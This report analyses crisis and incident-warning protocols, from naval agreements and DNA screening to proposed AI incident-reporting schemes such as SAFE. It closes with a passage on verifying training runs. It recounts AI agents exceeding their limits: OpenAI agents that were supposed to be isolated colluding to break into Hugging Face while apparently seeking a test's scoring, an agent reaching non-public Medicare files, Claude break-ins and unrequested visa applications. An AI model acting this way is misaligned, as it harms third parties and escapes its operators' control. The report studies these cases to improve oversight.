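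The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, applies whenever their ships or aircraft operate near each other. Crews signal their intentions by flag, light or radio, using the international code that merchant ships also use and special signals that the navies worked out for military activities such as launching aircraft. Ships must keep clear of each other and may not stage mock attacks or shine searchlights at each other's bridges. Each side gives mariners three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships. The negotiators could not agree on a minimum distance between ships, so they left it to the captains' judgement.

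Both crews witness any breach, and they often film each other. The navies pass complaints through their attachés, and officers from both sides meet once a year to review the incidents. The meetings are private, so one navy can criticise the other's captains without starting a public quarrel.

American and Soviet naval officers credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with a large fall in dangerous incidents, although relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s. The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 was a better test because the two governments were close to a confrontation. Their navies had roughly 150 ships in the Mediterranean and avoided a serious collision.

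The agreement has worked less well where the governments disagreed about their rights. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union to assert a right of passage that the Soviet government denied. The Soviet ships warned by radio that they had orders to strike, and the Americans understood the warning, but the Soviet ships still bumped both American vessels. In April 2016, Russian jets flew extremely close to an American destroyer in the Baltic, in what its crew took for a simulated attack. The agreement was still in force, but the American government could do little except protest.

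### Notices on a fixed form

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow. They opened the next year and are staffed around the clock. Unlike the hotline, they carry routine notices. Each type of notice has fixed fields, so a duty officer can translate it in minutes and see at once if anything is missing.

A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The other side is mostly expected to stay calm. Its radar operators can compare a rising missile's path with the notice instead of guessing whether an attack has begun. Satellites and radar also detect unannounced launches.

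The number of notices grew as later treaties added new kinds. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, or almost six a day. Russia then suspended its participation because of the conflict over Ukraine and stopped sending the treaty's notices. The United States later stopped sending its own, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

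But Russia said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. When it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, it alerted Washington through the centres about half an hour beforehand. New START notices mainly reassured the receiver that the sender was keeping to the limits on its arsenal. Launch notices are closer to self-enforcing because they also protect the sender from retaliation by a country that mistakes the missile for an attack.

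### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China also have direct lines, but Chinese officials have several times left American calls unanswered. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. The American ambassador tried for about 12 hours to reach somebody in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

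China has also cut off contact on purpose. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks with the US, including those on safety at sea. The US and Chinese presidents did not agree to resume them until November 2023.

One explanation is that Chinese duty officers lack the power to speak for their leaders, who want to settle their position first. A better hotline procedure might help with that. Another is that China sees the American patrols near its coast as the real problem, and some Chinese analysts have argued that a working hotline encourages these patrols by making them safer for the Americans. On that view, the risk of an accident is useful to China. The Soviet Union had a large ocean-going navy that operated close to American ships, so both navies gained from the 1972 agreement. But American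 forces patrol China's coast far more than Chinese forces patrol America's, so the benefits of safer encounters look uneven to China.

In 2014, the American and Chinese navies and about 20 others adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures. A captain can use the code without asking the government for permission and without conceding any territorial claim. Such a code is easier to agree on than a commitment to answer a hotline during a political crisis.

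The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to build a sturdier crisis line called CATALINK. Its designers want to connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states through simple devices that keep working when ordinary networks fail. They favour open designs, so that each government can inspect the equipment instead of trusting a rival's. This would help with lost or forged messages, but not with a leader who chooses not to reply. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the same institute, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discuss the planned line for AI incidents and say that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis.

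### How DNA manufacturers screen their orders

DNA manufacturers face a problem that looks more like AI developers', because the rivals are companies and caution costs them money. A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a manufacturer, which makes the DNA and posts it. Most orders are for harmless research, but a few sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* embarrassed the industry by having a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address.

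In 2009, several leading manufacturers of synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol for screening orders.

1. It compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins.
2. It checks who the customer is and whether the customer appears on any official list of barred buyers.
3. If either check raises a concern, an expert looks at the order and may ask the customer to explain what it is for.
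4. The company fills the order or refuses it, and it contacts the authorities if it suspects a crime.
5. It keeps a record of the order for several years.

When a company finds a match or doubts a customer, it is expected to review the order and perhaps refuse it. Any report goes to a government, which in the United States usually means the FBI. The consortium's members apply the protocol themselves and vouch for their own compliance, which nobody outside the company routinely checks.

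Expert reviews account for much of the burden of screening. Suppose the software flags one order in a hundred and one order in a million is malicious. Experts then have to review 10,000 flagged orders for every malicious one, and the honest customers who placed the other 9,999 have to wait. A manufacturer that skips the reviews can deliver faster and charge less, while bearing only a tiny part of the risk it creates. Screening therefore has the same payoffs as the safety restraint in the ten-developer example.

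Leading manufacturers screen anyway, probably because a scandal would hurt them badly and they prefer their own rules to stricter ones written by governments. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

Shared tools have made screening cheaper. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, offers free open-source software for checking sequences and helps manufacturers use it. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a free service that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so manufacturers don't have to reveal their customers' sequences, which may be trade secrets, and the foundation doesn't have to publish a list of dangerous ones. In 2024 ISO published a standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, that includes screening. Compliance is voluntary, but buyers can now ask for it instead of writing their own conditions.

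### A quiet repair in 2025

AI protein design became an unplanned test of whether the industry could repair its screening together. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a *Science* study led by Microsoft researchers, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) checked whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins. The screening programs missed some of the redesigned sequences, and some programs did much worse than others.

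The researchers then followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, privately reporting the vulnerability to the gene synthesis consortium, government officials and the makers of the screening software. Several software makers developed upgrades, which reached DNA manufacturers before the study came out in October 2025. In a new test, the upgraded programs caught on average about 97% of the sequences that were most likely to work. The published article leaves out the sensitive details, and IBBIS decides which researchers may see them.

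The secret lasted from late 2023 until the researchers chose to publish, far longer than the 2008 name-system flaw stayed secret. Few people knew, and all of them wanted better screening. The repair was partial. Some sequences still get through, and it is hard to say how many of them would be dangerous because nobody made the proteins. The industry will need to repeat the exercise, since newer AI tools may require further upgrades.

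### The gap left by firms that do not screen

Screening software, however good, helps only at companies that use it. If the consortium's estimate is right, companies with about a fifth of the world's capacity are under no obligation to follow its protocol, though some of them screen anyway. Partial coverage will stop careless or impulsive buyers, but it gives much less protection against a determined one, who needs only one willing seller.

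Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a 2023 exercise approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that good screening should have questioned, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. Some of those companies didn't screen, and others screened badly. The public would not have learned about either problem without such exercises.

Governments can close part of the gap through their purchases, as ports did with oil tankers. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers that they would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that attest to screening. This would have given companies a commercial reason to screen, whatever their rivals did. But in May 2025 the new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Sharing a protocol had made it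 fairly easy to agree on a method, but the last few companies still had no lasting reason to adopt it.

### Two vocabularies with a central body behind them

Nuclear regulators and health ministries also use common vocabularies for emergencies, but they rely on a standing international organisation. Mengesha presents the nuclear scale as a model for AI because nobody has to renegotiate the meaning of terms during a crisis, and the health rules because they set deadlines for passing on a warning.

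The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. Each step represents an event about ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains the scale and circulates the ratings, but the country where the event happens assigns them. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 after six days and to 7 a month after the accident began. France's regulator had already said publicly that it was at least a 6. The shared scale made the disagreement obvious, but it did not stop Japan, which had the most to lose, from giving a low rating at first.

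The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO can also ask about outbreaks it hears of from other sources, and its director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency.

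The WHO can't stop other countries from penalizing one that reports a disease threat honestly. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it promptly. Within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice, and other governments could see that reporting the variant had hurt South Africa.

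| Protocol | Trigger | Expected response | Who checks | Weak point in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning | Over 1% chance of impact | Notify the UN, keep observing | Three orbit centres | Mission planning did not start |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | A leader's judgement | Deliver the message promptly | Operators test the line only | Threats and false excuses |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Ships or aircraft operating nearby | Signal and keep clear | Both crews, then a yearly review | Disputes over rights |
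| Missile launch notices | A planned launch | Do not mistake it for an attack | Satellites and radar | Notice can come very late |
| DNA screening | A match or a doubtful customer | Review, perhaps refuse | Mostly the company itself | Firms that do not screen |
| INES | A nuclear event | Rate it and tell the IAEA | The country concerned | Low first ratings |
| Health Regulations | Two of four questions answered yes | Notify the WHO within 24 hours | The WHO, from other sources | Penalties for honest reporters |

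### What the successes have in common

The protocols that worked best required little effort, such as passing on a notice or steering clear of another ship, and each party benefited quite directly. When a protocol required something more demanding, the parties used their discretion, as SMPAG did, or left it to others, as some DNA manufacturers do.

The receiver could usually also check the message against evidence the sender did not control. Astronomers had their own telescopes, missile crews had radar, and naval officers could watch the other ship. The public has no equivalent check on DNA screening, so it depends on the companies' word and an occasional exercise. An AI developer warned about a rival's model would often be in the same position, because the evidence is on the rival's computers.

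Regular use kept the channels working. The hotline's operators sent hourly tests, the navies met every year, and SMPAG's members were already meeting weekly for an exercise about a hypothetical asteroid when a real one appeared. People who had practised with the forms already knew whom to write to and what to say in an emergency. The calls that China did not answer came on lines with little routine traffic, although that lack of use may have been a symptom of mistrust as well as a reason the calls went unanswered.

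Those who reported honestly also had little to fear. Nobody blamed the astronomers for finding an asteroid with the telescope in Chile, and a navy could admit to an incident in a closed meeting. South Africa had no such protection. A developer that reports its own AI incident would be closer to South Africa's position than to the astronomers', because the first report of the danger would also reveal the developer's mistake.

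These protocols had time to mature. The navies had years of collisions before they agreed on signals, and the Chelyabinsk meteor influenced the triggers for responding to asteroids before 2024 YR4 tested them. Mengesha warns that there may be no chance to learn from experience in this way with AI, because a single failure could cause severe harm and leave little time to respond. AI incidents are also harder to classify than asteroids, which differ mainly in size, date and chance of impact. Developers could at least start exchanging routine notices now about minor incidents, where mistakes in the details would do little harm.

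## How would an AI developer or a state warn the others of an incident?

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft protocol for AI incident warnings. Companies would confidentially report accidents involving AI agents to a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would look for recurring failures and recommend safeguards. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies mostly investigate such incidents internally, so their findings rarely reach anyone else.

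### What SAFE members would have to report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, or breached confidential information. Members would also report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised.

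Under SAFE, a member would have to report a break-in regardless of intent, even if its agent had treated the real target as a simulated one. This rule would remove the doubt about whether the three Claude break-ins counted. Anthropic could state in its report that it saw them as mainly an operational failure, but it would still have to file one.

The rule about continued probing is weaker, because it depends on what the operator suspects. A developer that barely monitors its agents will rarely suspect anything, so it may have less to report than a careful one.

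Near misses could be the most useful reports. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes cases where an AI agent probes a boundary and fails, although other companies run similar agents. He adds that the usual way of disclosing software flaws doesn't fit these cases, because when an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue or flaw to assign a number to.

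The draft sets a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, if security, the law and any investigation allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

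Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour deadline, which Axios leaves out. The two accounts are compatible because customers and affected organisations may be different groups.

Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, and the permissions and credentials it held. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares this to an aircraft's flight recorder. Here the recorder is the harness, the software that connects a model to the systems it acts on. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence and objects that such a list also determines which incidents the institution can recognize, because it would miss any event that left none of these records.

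### Why a company might stay silent

SAFE has no safe harbour, which is a legal guarantee that regulators or courts will not use a voluntary report against the company that sent it. Its designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but TinyFish shows that NASA's system relies heavily on protections that SAFE lacks.

A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, instead of to the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes the pilot's identity before anyone else sees the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offences. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed over a million reports, and TinyFish says no reporter's identity has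 ever leaked.

SAFE reports would go to the alliance. The draft lists removing identities as a principle, but the alliance had not put it into practice by August. Even a good method of doing so would protect an AI developer less than a pilot, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and perhaps ten frontier developers. A report about a swarm of agents that attacked a model-sharing platform would identify its sender even without a name. Immunity would therefore matter more than anonymity, and only governments can grant it.

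The American government's Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. CNA's account doesn't mention this protection for AI companies, so it remains uncertain. The 2015 law that protects American companies when they exchange information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

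The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing what it knows about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But SAFE would have companies describe harm that their own agents did to other people, which is much more awkward than sharing threat intelligence, usually about an attack by somebody else.

### Who would run it

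Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat were among the companies that wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation now runs the alliance. The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

Outsiders have some reason to doubt that SAFE would be neutral. Nvidia set up the alliance, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents it as a case for open AI models. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes him as blaming closed models for blocking Hugging Face's investigation of the attack, which an open model then helped to contain. *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that the company wanted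 to get ahead of the debate on regulation.

A bigger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not on the alliance's list of members, so the two developers whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents would have no duty to report the next one. SAFE might still hear of it from a victim that is a member, such as Hugging Face.

SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Weatherford said in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of companies that wanted to join the alliance. Joining commits nobody to report anything until the members adopt a final text.

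### What the leading developers already share

The absent developers have an exchange of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, consists of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that members may share:

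- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards;
- threats from people who want to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which limits what a developer gives away to its rivals. A break-in by an AI agent at another company does not fit the list neatly. A member would probably report it as evidence of a dangerous capability, and could then describe what the model can do without naming the company it harmed.

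The forum says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year, but it doesn't say what the improvements were. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members in July 2026, yet Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

The forum distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. It would have companies share most near misses rather than report them. It argues that if the law made companies report every anomaly, the volume would make serious cases hard to find and companies would grow wary of talking at all. It also warns against making sharing trigger a legal duty to report, since companies would then share less. The concern about incentives is fair, but a complete separation would leave governments unaware of what developers were telling each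 other.

### Reports from outside researchers

People outside a company often find faults in its models but may not know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes many competing places to report a flaw, with little information passing between them even when a flaw in one developer's model is likely to affect another's. Its researchers reviewed 12 existing forms and proposed formats, and consulted people who send reports, people who receive them and other experts. They then built an open-source form that collects the information the various recipients require, so it can connect the existing schemes instead of replacing them.

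The reporting form has to be easy to fill in and easy to sort, but each extra question that helps the recipient also discourages the sender. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* reports that the team tested its earlier ideas with hundreds of people probing AI systems at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and now has a working demonstration.

Of all these schemes, FLARE-AI comes closest to pure coordination, because an outside researcher who reports a jailbreak wants the recipient to understand it and usually has nothing to hide. A developer reporting a break-in by its own agent could use much the same form, but a better form would not protect the developer from bad press or a lawsuit.

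### One event under several definitions

Older American definitions of a security incident were written for intrusions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said, in comments to NIST in March 2026, that these definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October filled part of this gap. Under them, an agent's uninstructed action can be a "control incident" even if nobody broke in.

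US state laws define incidents mainly by the harm they cause. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, counts the theft of a model or a loss of control over one as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

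The White House has been much less precise. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Users find jailbreaks all the time, so applying that list literally would produce the flood of reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is in charge of these protocols, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. In mid-November he was still briefing the task force on progress. The group has warned companies that it will not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has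 not yet defined which incidents they must report.

A minor incident shows how far the definitions diverge. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Nobody had told the model to apply for visas, but anyone may open a public form, so it is doubtful whether the model entered a system without authorisation.

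| Event | SAFE draft | October federal practices | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Probably not, as nobody was injured |
| Access to non-public Medicare files | Yes | Very likely | Probably not |
| False visa applications | Doubtful | Probably, if significant | No |
| Agent probes a boundary and fails | Some cases | Yes, as a near miss, if a control incident was foreseeable | No |

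These are interpretations of the definitions, and lawyers might disagree with some of them. A developer that followed only the California law could have reported none of the four incidents, while one that followed the federal practices would have recorded most of them. The first developer's incident count would look much better than the second's, even if their agents behaved identically.

### Clocks that start at different moments

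The deadlines for reporting vary as well. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

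New York's 72-hour deadline may be no stricter than California's 15-day deadline, because the two periods can start at different times. Suppose a developer notices something odd in its logs on the first of the month and needs 20 days to establish what happened. If "discovery" means the first sign of trouble, the California report is due on the 16th. The New York report is due on the 24th, three days after the developer establishes what happened.

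OpenAI has made a similar promise to Singapore, whose government asked the large AI companies in October to share details of incidents immediately. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would alert those affected as soon as it was "confident" that an incident had occurred, but he would not commit to a timetable. He explains in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to hear as soon as the company knows anything. The Frontier Model Forum similarly asks for enough time for a thorough analysis.

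Staged deadlines like SAFE's do much to solve this, because the first notice can be short and uncertain and the analysis can follow weeks later. A developer could meet nearly every deadline by sending a brief notice within the shortest one and then updating it, so the differences between deadlines are mostly a nuisance. Differing definitions of an incident are a bigger problem, because an event that falls outside a rule's definition never triggers its deadline.

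### The Hugging Face attack on the SAFE timetable

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the test was scored. Mboizi reports that Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

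The table applies SAFE's deadlines to these dates, first counting from the end of the attack and then from OpenAI's finding.

| SAFE step | Counted from 13 July | Counted from 20 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the victim | At once | At once | Hugging Face had already found the attack |
| Report to the exchange | 17 July | 24 July | No exchange existed, but OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
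| Preliminary public report | 12 August | 19 August | First disclosure on 21 July |
| Update on repairs | 11 October | 18 October | Technical report on 26 August |

OpenAI was well ahead of the timetable counting from 20 July, but if the count had begun at the end of the attack, the deadline for its first report would have passed three days before it knew there was anything to report. OpenAI took seven days to connect the attack with its own agents and one more to tell the public, so even if SAFE had required a report within an hour, the public would have learned of OpenAI's part at most a day earlier.

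The victim's warning on 16 July was the more useful one for a fast response. A developer testing hacking agents that week could have read it and checked its own logs. An exchange that let victims report attacks of unknown origin and required every member to search for a match might have saved several of the seven days.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files. OpenAI identified the incident in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by e-mailing a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of the mailbox, and Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been a lot faster.

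Since the finding could have come at any point in August, the table gives the two extremes.

| | If found on 1 August | If found on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Days from access to finding | 44 | 74 |
| SAFE report due | 6 August | 4 September |
| Days from finding to notice | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the 84 days spent before the finding | 52% | 88% |

Either way, OpenAI would have missed SAFE's four-day deadline, by six to 35 days. A binding deadline would have helped here, unlike in the Hugging Face case. But even if OpenAI had written to the Australian government within minutes of its finding, the government would not have heard until at least six weeks after the intrusion.

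The four-day report would also have gone to the exchange, but Australia is not a member. The step that mattered most to Australia was notifying the affected organisation, and the draft sets no fixed deadline for this. It says only that a member should do so as soon as possible, while its 72-hour rule concerns customers. The draft would be stronger if the 72-hour rule applied to anyone whose confidential data an agent had reached.

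### How to find incidents sooner

OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review old records. Staff had to search 50 petabytes of data, using AI to pick out material for people to examine. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert in July, the Australian government might still not know about it. According to CNA, some other incidents became known only after independent researchers found them.

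Delays of this length seem to be common. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. This figure includes both the time a company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to disclose it. The typical delay could well be longer, because the list can't include incidents that companies have yet to find or admit.

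OpenAI had the recordings of the Medicare intrusion all along but no particular reason to review them. The comparison with a flight recorder is misleading on this point, because everybody notices when an aircraft crashes, and investigators then look for the recorder.

A deadline that starts with detection can make matters slightly worse, because a developer that never searches its records never has to report. One remedy is to set a deadline for searching as well. If developers had to review their agents' records every 30 days, the records of any incident would be reviewed within 30 days, and OpenAI could have found the Medicare access by 18 July. The review would have to be good enough to spot the access, and reviewing that much data would be expensive.

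Shared findings could make it easier to search for incidents. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE might publish detection rules and reusable tests, so that every other company can look for a pattern found in one company's logs. OpenAI's disclosure had roughly this effect on Anthropic in July. The main benefit of a prompt report may be that others find their own incidents sooner.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

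Warnings between states are at a much earlier stage. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the American government said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government said it valued the American use of the term. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

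The difference over the name may be harmless diplomacy, but the gaps in the agreement are more serious. The two countries have agreed to have a channel but not yet on a protocol for using it. Neither government has publicly set a threshold for sending a message, named a contact point, chosen a format or said what the receiver must do in reply.

A reporting threshold matters because the two sides could otherwise expect different things. If the United States plans to report only attacks on infrastructure and China expects to hear of every escaped agent, China will mistake ordinary silence for concealment. A contact point matters for the reason Australia discovered, and calls can go unanswered when nobody is obliged to reply, as happened on older military lines.

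Lee and Hedlin raise the more basic objection that neither government yet receives from its own companies the information it would have to pass on. If the statistics portal in June had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had nothing to send until OpenAI looked through its records in August. Even then, OpenAI had no specific federal duty to report the incident. In China, it is unclear which of several ministries and agencies a developer would notify first.

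The objection is strong if the channel carries only warnings, but weaker if it can also be used to ask questions. A ministry that has detected an intrusion can ask whether an American company's agent was responsible, and the US government can check with a handful of developers within hours. The World Health Organization can already make this kind of inquiry about outbreaks. If Hugging Face had asked every developer testing hacking agents in July, it might have had an answer before the 20th.

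Questions and answers would be especially useful between rival states because an escaped agent can look like a state's hackers. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI had not connected it with its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those days deciding how to respond to what looked like an American attack. A quick message saying that a company's agent had acted without instructions could calm the situation. A government could also send the same message to excuse a deliberate attack, so the receiver would need some supporting evidence.

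### What a cross-border message would need

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 comparison of nine safety-critical industries, identifies seven basic choices in designing a reporting system, one of which is what happens after a report. The fields below therefore cover both the incident and what the sender wants from the receiver. Each field addresses a problem that arose in one of the recent cases.

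| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Incident number, with numbered updates | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the same attack separately, on 16 and 21 July |
| Sender, and a contact on duty | Australia's notice went to a public mailbox |
| Dates of first action, detection and sending | In the Medicare case these fell in June, August and September |
| Organisation and country affected | Anthropic had still not reached one of its agents' three victims when it went public |
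| Who ran the agent, and whether anyone instructed the action | OpenAI took until 20 July to link the Hugging Face attack to its agents |
| Model and version, and who else is running it | Only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's list gave the exact model and version |
| Limit crossed, in agreed terms | The false visa applications count under some definitions only |
| Whether the activity has stopped | Fifteen outside machines ran the package that Claude had uploaded |
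| How sure the sender is | Governments disagree on how much analysis should precede a warning |
| Records kept, and who may inspect them | OpenAI had 50 petabytes that nobody outside could search |
| Action requested, and a date for the reply | Anthropic searched its records in July by choice |

The message should leave out how the agent got in, at least until others have closed the same gap. The sender should also be able to answer "unknown" to any question. On 20 July, OpenAI could have named the victim, the dates and the models and said that its agents were probably responsible, although its full technical report took another five weeks. If the message had required a root cause, OpenAI would have had to wait for the investigation before sending it. Even now, fewer than a quarter of the disclosures in Manifold's list fully explain the cause.

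## Can rivals check each other's compliance without a trusted inspector?

A developer that secretly breaks a limit on training leaves no traces on anyone else's machines, whereas a break-in by an AI agent often leaves traces on the system it attacked. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. Rivals could tell which was trained by inspecting the code, the data and the finished weights, but these are also what a developer most wants to keep from them. A state may also have military uses to hide.

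An inspector who studies a rival's methods can't unlearn them. Researchers have therefore looked for checks in which a machine that both sides have examined handles the secrets and releases only a short answer, such as whether the run kept to the limit. This reduces the need to trust an inspector but requires both sides to trust the machine.

### Checking one training run, step by step

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the developer splits its weights across many. Shavit's scheme uses the piece on each chip as a fingerprint of the training run.

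It also relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with that hash. A developer that hands over a hash therefore commits to one version of a file without showing the file to anyone.

1. Governments register every advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and keep track of who owns it.
2. During training, each chip's built-in software pauses at random moments, copies the piece of the weights it is holding and stores a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.
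3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which consists of the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved copies of the whole model. It gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from the register, confirms their serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The developer can send the chips to a neutral site if it doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre.
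5. For each stored hash, the developer loads the matching transcript into a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. These computers rerun a few stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. The match will be close but not exact, because hardware adds a little noise.
6. The same computers test whether the run broke the rule, for example by using too much computing power, training on forbidden data or producing a model that scores above an agreed level. Only the result comes out.

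A developer that refused to cooperate at any step would arouse suspicion, much as a company does when it locks out its auditors.

### How many chips the inspector has to examine

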